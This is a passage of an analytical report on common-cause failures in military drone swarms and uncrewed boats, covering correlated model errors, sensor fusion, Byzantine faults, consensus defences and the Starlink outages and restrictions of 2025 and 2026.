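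Boats stopped unexpectedly in both May and July, but the July accident involved an interaction between two systems, as one boat stopped and another failed to avoid it. Either problem alone would have done less damage, and there is no sign that the two boats shared a defect. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that software failures and human error were both involved, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

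The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which provided autonomy software for some of the vessels. The Pentagon did not explain why, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product, so the pause does not establish which program was at fault.

The beta-factor model does not cover this kind of accident, in which one boat's failure put another in danger. Using more suppliers might even make such accidents more likely, because engineers have to test each pair of suppliers' programs together. Two programs form one pair, but five form ten.

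### The CrowdStrike outage

One faulty update can crash millions of computers at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent such an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

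CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis traced the crash to a small file that defined the suspicious activity the program looked for. The file used 21 inputs, but the installed program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. The mismatch had been harmless for months because earlier files did not use the last input. A bug in the company's automatic checker let the new file through, and the company released it to everyone at once.

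Some customers had kept Falcon a version or two behind to avoid bad releases. This didn't protect them, because the delay applied to the program and not to these files. A military could have the same problem if it tested each release of its drone software for months but sent new settings and recognition models straight to the fleet.

Crews may update drones only on the ground between missions, so a bad update is less likely to spread within minutes than it is on office computers, but the correction also takes longer to arrive. The CrowdStrike fault was obvious as soon as it struck, whereas a drone with a faulty recognition model would keep flying, and its operators might not notice the fault until the drone attacked the wrong target.

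### Why recognition models make the same mistakes

Models trained on similar images can share weaknesses caused by gaps in those images. If nearly every warship in the training set appears on open sea in clear weather, models with different designs may all learn to use the surrounding water as a clue, and then do badly on a warship in a crowded harbour. Developers also commonly adapt the same publicly released model, so two products can share a weakness that neither company introduced.

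Each model's accuracy does not reveal whether two models fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this overlap with a statistic called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means the models always fail on the same images.

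Suppose two hypothetical models are each right on 90% of images. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so expected agreement would be 82%. If a test instead finds both wrong on 7%, then both are right on 87%, observed agreement is 94%, and κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. Joint mistakes are then seven times as common as they would be with independent errors, although each model's accuracy is still 90%.

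Geirhos and colleagues tested image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes. Networks with very different designs were highly consistent with one another, but only slightly more consistent with people than expected by chance. A human reviewer may therefore be a more independent check than a second network, provided the reviewer has time to look and does not simply accept the machine's label. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so current models may be more or less consistent.

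The larger recent measurements of correlated errors come from language models, which are easy to compare because hundreds of them have answered the same multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a CV-assessment task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

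Some of the overlap was easy to explain, as when Meta had built one model on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and examined the 160 that every model got wrong. Each of these had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% of the models, or eight, would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. A few of these questions may have errors in the answer key, which would also make good models appear to fail together.

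More accurate language models tend to make more correlated errors. This is a reason not to expect targeting models to fail more independently as they improve, although language models provide only indirect evidence about targeting models.

Research on deceptive inputs, which people alter deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer, has similarly found that an input that deceives one model often deceives others trained on similar data. An enemy might therefore be able to deceive a swarm without access to its exact model. Distance, angle and weather can make these inputs less effective than they are in a laboratory, but any remaining weakness is common to all drones that use the same model.

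### Staged updates

In a staged update, engineers send new software to a few machines, watch for problems and then widen the release. CrowdStrike adopted this approach for its detection files after the outage. If the bad file had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company would probably have stopped the release there.

A swarm's recognition models need the same treatment as its code, particularly as militaries retrain them faster. Small Wars Journal (2026) described an exercise in which an autonomous swarm sank a retired American warship, the former USS Simpson. Deployable data centres there processed images of more than 20 classes of ship, which shortened the training of targeting models. Faster retraining lets a force add unfamiliar ships sooner, but leaves less time to notice a batch of mislabelled images.

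A staged update catches only the faults that appear during the trial. Suppose five drones with new software fly 20 missions each without a failure. If the flights are independent, those 100 successes rule out a failure rate above about 3% per flight with 95% confidence. But if all the flights took place over the same desert range in the same week, they are much weaker evidence of how the software will perform in a winter forest. The Patriot timing error might well have passed such a trial, because it became serious only after many hours of continuous operation.

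Delaying a software fix to test it also carries risks in war, and a unit that is losing most of its drones may reasonably prefer a lightly tested fix to none. Anduril says heavy electronic warfare early in the Ukraine war left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%, and that its own Altius and Ghost drones struggled too, Chomsky reports. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that its teams now "push software updates in real time".

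*Machine Failing* also favours frequent updates, citing the 2021 Kabul airlift as a case where an iterative approach reduced safety risks. Quick updates can still be staged to some extent. One unit could try a fix for a few hours before the others install it, and every vehicle could keep the previous version ready to restore.

### Mixed software and unfamiliar tests

Buying different vehicles does not protect a fleet against a shared bug if they all run the same software. In a 2024 Navy exercise, Anduril's Lattice software connected seven types of uncrewed boat, three types of drone aircraft and an underwater vehicle, according to the company's account in Defense Advancement's *Battle Exercise Demonstrations for Simultaneous Command and Control Software*. A fault in such common software could affect vehicles in the air, on the surface and underwater. If the fleet used two different programs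 instead, the military would have to test and update both and make sure they work together.

A military could also require two recognition models to agree before an attack. If the two invented models above made independent errors, this requirement would cut wrong answers to a yes-or-no question from 10% to 1%. If κ is 0.67, both models are wrong 7% of the time, so the second model removes only 30% of the errors. The requirement would also block some correct attacks, since a mistake by either model would stop them.

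Buyers should test for such joint failures on images from places, seasons and sensors that neither supplier used in training, because even small changes in the images can reduce accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports that the accuracy of a wide range of models dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on new photographs, which were collected by closely following the method behind a standard image benchmark. The models are old, but a battlefield would differ from a training set much more than those photographs did.

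Tests can also use the wrong settings. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defence systems need vastly different software settings in field tests and in real use. A swarm could therefore pass every trial and then be used in war with settings those trials did not cover.

### When stopping is not safe

Designers also have to choose a fallback, which is what a vehicle does when its own checks find a problem. Idling is usually a good choice for a boat in a test, because the boat floats, the people nearby are on the same side, and a support vessel can tow it home. Even then, idling carries some risk, as the July collision showed. It suits aircraft less well, since a hovering drone soon runs out of power and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air.

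In combat, an idle boat is an easy target, and a crew that comes to tow it may be one too. The enemy may also capture the boat if nobody recovers it in time. In September 2026, Iran said it had seized an American underwater drone, an Anduril Dive-LD, near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a US military spokesperson, the drone had malfunctioned and lain there for more than a day beforehand. He said it had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. This was one vehicle, and he did not explain the defect, so it may have had nothing to do with a safety rule.

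The danger is greater when a whole swarm stops together, because whatever it was protecting loses that protection at once. A bad instruction can cause this, and so can a lost communications link, as when a Starlink outage left Navy test boats adrift. An enemy who worked out what makes a swarm stop would also have a reason to trigger it.

Ignoring the problem would often be worse for an armed vehicle, particularly if the fault is in its orders or its recognition model. One compromise is for the vehicle to hold its fire after a failed check but keep avoiding collisions and head for a recovery area chosen before launch. This still abandons the mission, and it depends on navigation and collision-avoidance software that may be faulty too. Writing the fallback as a small, separate program would reduce that dependence, though Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that its faults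 would be independent of those in the main software.

The choice is becoming more urgent for the Navy's own boats. BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, one of the two makes of boat involved in the July collision, has since taken part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

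## Shared sensor data and the common picture

Two drones with different recognition software can still make the same mistake if one passes its mistake to the other. Drones in a swarm combine their sensor data into a common picture, so a bad report can mislead drones whose own sensors and software work correctly.

Armed forces already use shared pictures of this kind. Ukraine's defence ministry describes its DELTA system as "a unified source for data exchange", which commanders at every level open on laptops, tablets and phones, according to RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications*. A commander may notice an implausible entry and question it, but in a swarm, planning software can act on the entry before anyone has looked at it.

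### From a sensor reading to a target

Suppose the camera on drone A records a farm truck carrying a long pipe. The raw reading is an array of pixels. Recognition software turns it into a local estimate, which consists of a label, a position and a measure of uncertainty. Here the estimate gives an 80% probability that the truck is a missile launcher. Drone A sends this estimate to its neighbours, whose software fuses (combines) it with the data they already have. Planning software then works through the list of targets and assigns an armed drone to the truck.

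The recognition software made the mistake in this case, but an error can enter at any stage. Glare can spoil a reading, and a drone that is wrong about its own position will misplace everything it detects. A message can arrive after the truck has moved. Fusion software can treat two reports of one truck as two trucks, and the planner may then send two weapons. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) describes mixed swarms in which sensing drones find the targets and separate attack drones carry the weapons, so the drone that strikes may be relying entirely on another drone's report.

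The error gets worse when other drones send A's estimate back to A. Drones B and C cannot see the truck and start at even odds, so they adopt A's 80% and return it. An 80% probability is odds of 4 to 1. If A's software treats the two replies as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds, 4 × 4 × 4, and gets 64 to 1, or about 98.5%. The common picture then appears to show three drones agreeing, although only A's camera has seen the truck, and only once.

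Counting the same information more than once, as if it were new evidence, is called double counting or rumour propagation. The exact remedy is to track where every piece of information came from and count it once. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that two members can combine their estimates correctly only if they know what information they already have in common. This requires a lot of record-keeping when messages reach a drone by several routes.

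Covariance intersection is a cheaper method for members that do not know how far their estimates overlap. For a single measured quantity, such as distance along a road, it combines two estimates with variances Pₐ and P_b (variance is the square of the standard deviation) like this:

1/P = ω/Pₐ + (1 − ω)/P_b

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. If both drones report a standard deviation of 10 metres, the combined figure is still 10 metres, so an echo adds no confidence. Software that assumed the two estimates were independent would give 7.1 metres. However, a second measurement that really is independent adds no confidence either, and Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* that the method is often too conservative.

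Covariance intersection also accepts each drone's stated uncertainty without checking it. As *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) explains, more confident estimates have more influence on the result. A recognition model that reports a wrong result with high confidence will therefore pull the common picture towards its mistake, even if the software never counts a report twice.

### Why extra sensors stop helping

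Now suppose that 50 drones each measure a target's position for themselves. Their errors may still be correlated, because they look through the same haze or use the same inaccurate map. If each reading has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of N readings is:

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of N readings, which is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. With N = 50, σ = 10 metres and ρ = 0.2, this is 100 × 10.8 / 50, or 21.6 square metres. The typical error is therefore about 4.6 metres, compared with 1.4 metres if the readings were independent.

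| Number of drones | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m |
| 10 | 3.2 m | 5.3 m |
| 50 | 1.4 m | 4.6 m |
| 500 | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |

However large the swarm gets, the error never falls below σ√ρ, or about 4.5 metres. Five independent sensors would match that accuracy. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would cut the error of the 50 drones to 3.4 metres, a much bigger improvement than adding 450 drones. A designer could try to lower the correlation by mixing cameras with radar or having the drones view the target from different sides.

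The drones cannot detect the shared part of the error by comparing their readings, because it shifts every reading in the same direction. In this example the readings would scatter by about 8.9 metres around their own average. Software that assumed the errors were independent would divide that by √50 and report an error of 1.3 metres, less than a third of the real figure. Engineers have to measure ρ by checking the readings against targets whose positions they know, and ρ may differ in other weather or against an enemy who uses decoys.

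### One stuck sensor

Taking a single average requires one node to collect all the readings. A swarm with no central node can use consensus averaging instead. Each drone repeatedly replaces its estimate with an average of its own and its neighbours' estimates. If every drone follows this rule and the network is well enough connected, their estimates all converge on one value.

Suppose five drones, all in contact with one another, are locating a vehicle at the 100-metre mark on a road. Four of them read 98, 99, 101 and 102 metres. The fifth has a faulty sensor and keeps reporting 200. In each round, every working drone replaces its estimate with the average of all five values. Their estimates are 120 metres after the first round, 136 after the second and about 149 after the third. They reach about 189 after ten rounds and 199 after twenty.

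A single average would have been wrong by 20 metres. Repeated averaging increases the error because the stuck sensor supplies 200 again in every round while the influence of the original good readings fades. This can happen without an attack, but an enemy who controlled one drone could cause it deliberately.

### Discarding extreme reports

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a simple defence. The designer chooses F, the maximum number of faulty neighbours a drone should have to withstand. In each round, a drone discards the F highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the F lowest of those below it. If a side has fewer than F values, the drone discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

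With F = 1, all four working drones in the road example discard the value of 200 metres. After one round their estimates are between 100 and 100.7 metres, and they settle at about 100.7.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the working members' values stay within the range of those members' starting values. Whether the members also agree depends on the network. To tolerate F faulty members, the network must be linked so that, for any two groups that do not overlap, either every member of one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups do. Five fully linked drones meet this condition for F = 2, so they can withstand two faulty members that broadcast the same false value to everyone.

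A network can be well connected by an ordinary measure and still fail to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four, with each member linked to everyone in its own group and two members of the other. The network would stay connected after losing any four members. But if the two groups start with different values and F = 2, every member discards both outside values as extreme, and the groups never agree, even though nothing is faulty.

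Checking the condition is also hard, because the number of pairs of groups grows quickly with the size of the network. A network of 14 members has about 2.4 million pairs, and one of 50 has more than 10²³. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) identifies this as an obstacle to using the condition in robot teams, whose links change as the robots move.

The evidence in the 2013 paper is a set of proofs and a simulation of a 14-member network. In the simulation, a malicious member pulled the others outside their starting range when they used plain averaging, but not when they discarded extreme values. Even then, it could steer them to any value inside that range. The problem grows with the spread of the honest readings, from modest at 4 metres to serious at 200 metres.

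### Members that send conflicting reports

A faulty or captured drone might also send different values to different neighbours. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave the fault its name, describes generals camped around a city who have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors.

Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a loyal lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The loyal lieutenant cannot tell which of the two is lying. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority. If messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree despite f traitors. A swarm of 100 could therefore withstand up to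 33 traitors, and a swarm of five only one.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because a traitor can no longer misreport someone else's order. Agreement still takes many messages. By Lamport and colleagues' formula, ten generals using their original method could need up to 3,024 messages to agree on one order despite three traitors, though combining messages reduces the number.

Drones can agree on a value that is false. Lamport and colleagues noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data, and their method only ensures that every processor uses the same data. They recommended that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computing sites. A drone with a broken sensor can also sign a false report, because a signature only proves who sent it.

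### When most of the swarm is wrong

Both defences work only while the number of faulty members stays within a limit, and a shared cause can push it past that limit at once. In the earlier beta-factor example, the chance that more than 33 of the 100 drones would fail independently was negligible, yet all 100 failed together on one mission in 200. Haze, a decoy, a shared recognition model or false satellite positions could mislead most of a swarm in the same way.

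In a variation on the example of the five drones on the road, the vehicle is still at 100 metres, but four drones mistake a decoy for it and read 150, 151, 152 and 153. The fifth has a better angle and correctly reads 100. With F = 1, the four misled drones discard the 100 as extreme. The fifth discards only the 153, so its estimate moves towards the others, and all five settle on 151. A majority vote would also choose the decoy, by four to one. Signatures would make no difference because every message is authentic.

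A filter that scores each sensor's report only by how much it differs from the group's cannot distinguish a broken sensor from the only working one. This would matter most if only one drone reported that the supposed launcher was an ambulance. A designer could let any single report of civilians suspend an attack until a person has looked at the images, but one faulty or captured drone could then block every attack.

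Some newer methods check messages against physical evidence about the sender, such as properties of its signal. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) explains that this reduces the need for dense communication, though the evidence is uncertain. These checks can help expose an impostor, but a genuine drone that has mistaken a decoy for a vehicle would pass.

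Keeping the drones partly independent is a more promising defence against shared mistakes. In *When Drones Learn from Each Other*, Dorigo and Heinrich (2026) argue that useful discoveries don't spread if drones interact too little, but that a single erroneous cue can dominate the group if they interact too much. Their proposal, which is a design principle rather than a tested system, is that drones should weight reports by reliability and keep learning for themselves.

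Disagreement can be useful for the same reason. RUSI asks how swarms from allied countries should resolve conflicts when their algorithms interpret the same information differently. The swarms need some way to settle on an action, but software that quickly merges their assessments may remove the only sign that one of the swarms is wrong.

### Kallenborn's argument

The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks that swarms are especially exposed to attacks on their information. In *InfoSwarms* (2022), he called them "fundamentally information-dependent weapons". Their members need data from one another as well as from the operator, which gives an enemy more to disrupt or falsify. In a 2020 study, he contrasted swarms with large numbers of unlinked drones, which have no connections for an enemy to attack. He listed fake data as a possible countermeasure to a swarm, and said that whether an enemy could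 manipulate its algorithms would depend on the degree of human control and on any built-in error detection.

The Modern War Institute's *From Electronic Warfare to Cyber and Beyond* argues that people can fall back on their own judgement when information fails, whereas drones may not be able to. It adds that more autonomy would reduce a drone's need for commands but might also make the drone easier to manipulate.

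Kallenborn's argument that links can spread false reports is convincing, since unlinked drones cannot pass them to each other. It is less clear that swarms are worse off overall. A lone drone that mistakes a decoy for a tank has no other view to check against, while other drones in a swarm may see the decoy better. So sharing data probably protects a swarm from false information that reaches a few members but exposes it to false information that reaches most of them. Kallenborn relied on open sources and qualitative reasoning. He calls current understanding of the subject "rudimentary" and asks for modelling and wargames.

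### Experiments with robots

*Error Cascades in Collective Behavior* (Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues, 2017) describes the largest physical demonstration of a spreading error, which involved no attacker. The researchers ran a simple counting rule on groups of 10 to about 1,000 small, stationary laboratory robots that exchanged infrared messages. Each robot estimated how many steps it was from a fixed starting robot by adding one to its neighbours' lowest estimate.

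A number that was too high usually did no harm, because a neighbour's lower one replaced it, but one that was too low spread outwards. It lasted longer as it travelled because the robots did not update in step. The group of 10 was stable, and groups of 100 recovered between cascades. In groups of 256 and 504 the cascades began to overlap, and groups of 1,000 never settled, although theory had predicted that the rule would correct itself. In Gauci and colleagues' model, making individual errors rarer would barely have helped the largest groups. A swarm that uses a different rule might cope much better, but a successful trial with ten drones is weak evidence that a thousand would work.

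Recent experiments with deliberately false reports have used far fewer physical robots. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), 12 laboratory robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while some of them acted as Byzantine attackers. The paper measured how far the agreed colour was from the true one and how long agreement took. It tested its reputation system over longer periods only in simulation, with four attackers.

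Robots can also vote to expel suspicious members. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested this in simulations, with some demonstrations on real robots. The swarm eventually removed the Byzantine robots and kept its estimation error low, but it also expelled many honest ones. One reason was a rule against collusion that flagged estimates too close to the swarm's average, so it began to flag honest robots as their estimates converged. Giving new robots voting power too early made this worse, because false members could help vote out honest ones.

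An attacker might also add fake members to the swarm, known as a Sybil attack, which undermines any defence that counts votes. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) simulated drones that shared maps while exploring 12 environments. With realistic flight dynamics and no attacker, the median honest drone's map had 67 false cells (small units of space). With a strong attacker and no defence, it had 21,691. When there was no attacker, adding one of the defences left the maps about as accurate, but four drones crashed over the 12 missions instead of one. That difference is too small to show that the defence caused the extra crashes.

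There is much less evidence from military systems. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* says that in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attack on Russian bombers, each drone matched its own camera feed to a target loaded before launch. A false report from one drone therefore had no obvious way to mislead the others. The article also says the US military has tested drones in New Mexico that share what they sense and adjust to it. No published result appears to show how far a false report spread in those tests.

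## Shared communications: outages, jamming and cut-offs

Losing communications stops a bad report from spreading through a swarm, but it also cuts off new orders, requests for approval and any command to stop. The best-documented cases of lost communications involve piloted or supervised vehicles rather than swarms, and most involve Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

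A link can fail by accident, because equipment breaks or too many vehicles use it at once. An enemy can also jam it, and the company or government that provides it can restrict it or switch it off. A drone may be unable to tell which of these happened, because in every case messages stop arriving. An accidental outage is about as likely on a quiet day as during a battle, but an enemy jams when losing the link would do the most harm, and a provider has most reason to withdraw service during a political dispute.

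### Outages and overload

In August 2025, the US Navy was testing two dozen uncrewed boats off California when Starlink failed worldwide. The boats drifted without contact, and the test stopped for almost an hour. Navy officials realised that Starlink was a single point of failure, according to MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents. These boats had lost an outside service, unlike the ones idled by their own software in May.

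Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would have to destroy many of them to disable it. Their number does not protect users against a fault in something the whole network shares, and the August outage affected millions of users. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department uses several resilient systems, but the boats evidently had no working backup that day. Connection problems had also disrupted Navy tests in the weeks before, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

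Overloading a shared network can stop a swarm even when nothing is broken. In April 2025, Starlink struggled during Navy tests of uncrewed boats and flying drones because controlling several vehicles at once used so much data. A Navy safety report said the tests had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

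A link that carries 60 megabits per second can serve 15 boats if each needs 4 for its video and controls. If 24 boats share the link equally, each gets only 2.5 megabits per second, so all 24 have too little capacity at the same time. A trial with ten boats would not reveal this problem. Designers can reduce the risk by having vehicles send still images when the link is crowded, and by giving priority to commands such as "stop", which need very little capacity.

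Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage during military operations because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. This is reasonable for accidental outages. If they added up to five hours a year, the link would be down about 0.06% of the time, and many vehicles would otherwise have a much worse link or none. The argument is weaker for jamming and political cut-offs, because their average frequency is a poor predictor of the chance of one at the worst moment.

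### What a vehicle does when it loses contact

Designers must decide how a vehicle will behave without its link and how long it should wait before treating the link as lost. A short wait makes the vehicle react to harmless gaps, while a long one leaves it acting on old orders. If every member of a swarm uses the same timer, an outage makes them all change behaviour at the same moment.

Stopping carries the same risks as when software idles a vehicle. It is tolerable for boats in a test, but not for a whole group in combat or for most aircraft.

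Returning to base is sensible for one drone, but a hundred drones that turn back together may converge on the same landing area, and without a link nobody can direct them to land in turn. The crew at the Melbourne drone show had a similar worry about sending the whole swarm home. A drone that retreats from a jammed area may also regain its link, receive the order to attack again and fly back into the jamming, and it could repeat this cycle many times.

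A drone that loses contact can instead continue its mission. This suits a survey flight, and it prevents the enemy from stopping an attack simply by jamming communications. But if the commander learns that the target is a school bus, or if the two sides agree to a ceasefire, nobody can call off the drones.

The most dangerous option is to attack a preset target whenever contact is lost, because an outage then triggers the attack. A worldwide failure like the one in August could cause every group with that setting to attack, including groups that commanders launched only as a precaution. If the drones can no longer coordinate, several may also select the same target.

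A safer compromise is to let a drone that loses its link complete an attack only if a person has already approved that particular target and the approval has not expired. Otherwise, the drone holds its fire and leaves, as it would after a failed software check. Each drone has its own assigned height and waiting time to reduce the risk of collisions. However, an enemy could then stop most attacks by jamming the link. Commanders who are losing a battle would be tempted to relax the rule, so they are most likely to drop it during the heaviest fighting.

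### The February 2026 Starlink block

Russian forces had been using smuggled Starlink terminals since at least 2024, mostly for communications on the ground. In late 2025 they began fitting large numbers of them to drones, including the Molniya, a cheap aircraft made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of about 30 kilometres. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Starlink let Molniya pilots attack moving vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front in January 2026. The link also resisted Ukrainian jamming.

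On 27 January, a Russian drone hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. Ukraine used the attack to press for restrictions on Starlink, according to The Insider's *No connection*. The drone may not have used Starlink, however. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who advises the government, thought its operators had used a mesh network or possibly Starlink.

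Ukraine and SpaceX then tightened access in stages. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection if they moved faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, which cut off most drones but not parked terminals. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist that would let only registered terminals work. He said on 5 February that the first approved group of terminals was working and that Russian terminals could not operate in Ukraine. These stages probably explain why the Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, while OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* gives 5 February.

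A whitelist can easily cut off legitimate users, but Beskrestnov said this one caused the Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered in time. Some Russian units tried to get back online by having other people register terminals for them. Ukrainian hackers set up fake registration services and, by their own account, collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

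### What the block changed

Russian commanders lost much of their ability to watch and direct the fighting. The Insider cites Russian war correspondents who complained that most command posts had no video feeds and that control in some sectors was back to how it had been in 2022. The correspondents support the war and had little reason to exaggerate a Russian setback, so their complaints are more credible than Ukrainian claims of success. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the block had not affected the intensity or effectiveness of drone operations, but other pro-war Russians dismissed his statement as public relations.

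The most specific estimate for drones comes from a Ukrainian commander, who said drone attacks became 20 to 40% less effective in February. Welsch repeats the estimate in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* but does not give a method. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Rubikon, the Russian drone centre that had publicised many of the deep strikes, posted no videos of new ones after the start of February. This is consistent with a sharp drop in deep strikes by Starlink drones, although the lack of videos is only indirect evidence.

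The available counts are less helpful than they look:

| Measure | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Ground engagements per day | 338 on 1 February | no more than 200 from 2 to 8 February |
| Long-range drones launched per night | 143 in January | 181 in February |
| Long-range drones not intercepted | 751 in January | 658 in February |

The fall in ground engagements is mostly due to measuring from an exceptionally heavy day. Engagements averaged about 180 a day in January and February, so fighting may have returned to normal.

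Long-range launches rose by 27%, but this does not show that the block failed, because most of these drones were Shahed-type and the Institute for the Study of War had seen no significant evidence that Russia used Starlink on Shaheds at scale. Fewer drones got through in February, but Welsch credits much of that improvement to Ukraine's new interceptor drones.

Claims about territory are even weaker evidence of what the block did. The Insider puts Ukraine's advance in the south in early February at more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, calculated from the Institute for the Study of War's information, or 49 by a more conservative estimate. According to OSW, some Ukrainian sources said the towns at the centre of the attack were contested rather than captured. NATO officials linked the advance directly to the block, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, and nobody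 can say how far they would have got if the Russians had kept their terminals.

Russia began replacing Starlink within days. On 9 February, Beskrestnov reported mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites. These were a poor replacement, at least for small units. Soldiers complained that the Yamal dishes were large, expensive and easily knocked out of alignment by wind, and that the connection was barely fast enough to send a message. Ukrainian commanders disagreed about how long recovery would take. One expected Russia to spend about six months looking for an alternative. Another thought substitutes could appear in one or two months, but that Russia would not match Starlink's efficiency for three to five years.

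### The limits on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's fast drones had kept working after February because special military accounts exempted them from the speed limit. Many used Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. The drones therefore depended on an exemption that Ukraine did not control.

On 14 October 2026 the exemption stopped working properly. Accounts differ on the speed at which drones lost contact. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives a range of 72 to 161 kilometres per hour for different units and vehicles. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a limit that began at 160, fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and then rose again. A Ukrainian corps cancelled some drone missions near Huliaipole, according to NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026), and other commanders reported losing drones.

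It is still unclear who made the decision. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes that account to two US officials and a Western official. At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that the president had made such a request, and Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. Early on, a Ukrainian charity's drone specialist could not rule out a software glitch. A drone's software is unlikely to tell a cut-off from a fault within seconds if people with days to investigate could not.

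The defence ministry had full service again by 24 October, with stable connections at more than 400 kilometres per hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). But on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that a limit of 161 kilometres per hour had been disrupting operations for several days along the entire front and in occupied areas (Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026)). SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but Zelenskyy did not believe this. In an interview on 24 November, he said that the limits were still in place, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

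The limit particularly harmed air defence. Ukraine flies interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and Zelenskyy said the interceptors lose contact with their operators above 100 miles (161 kilometres) per hour. The newest jet model manoeuvres at roughly 300 to 400 kilometres per hour, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy blamed the limit for Russian drone strikes on electrical substations. Russia was also sending far more drones. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times the August figure, so some would have got through even without the limit.

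### What carries over to swarms

Most of the drones in these cases had their own terminal and pilot and did not coordinate with one another, so the estimated 20 to 40% loss of effectiveness is a poor guide to what a swarm would lose. A swarm that can divide up its targets without a pilot might cope better with losing the satellite link, but its commander would also find it harder to call off.

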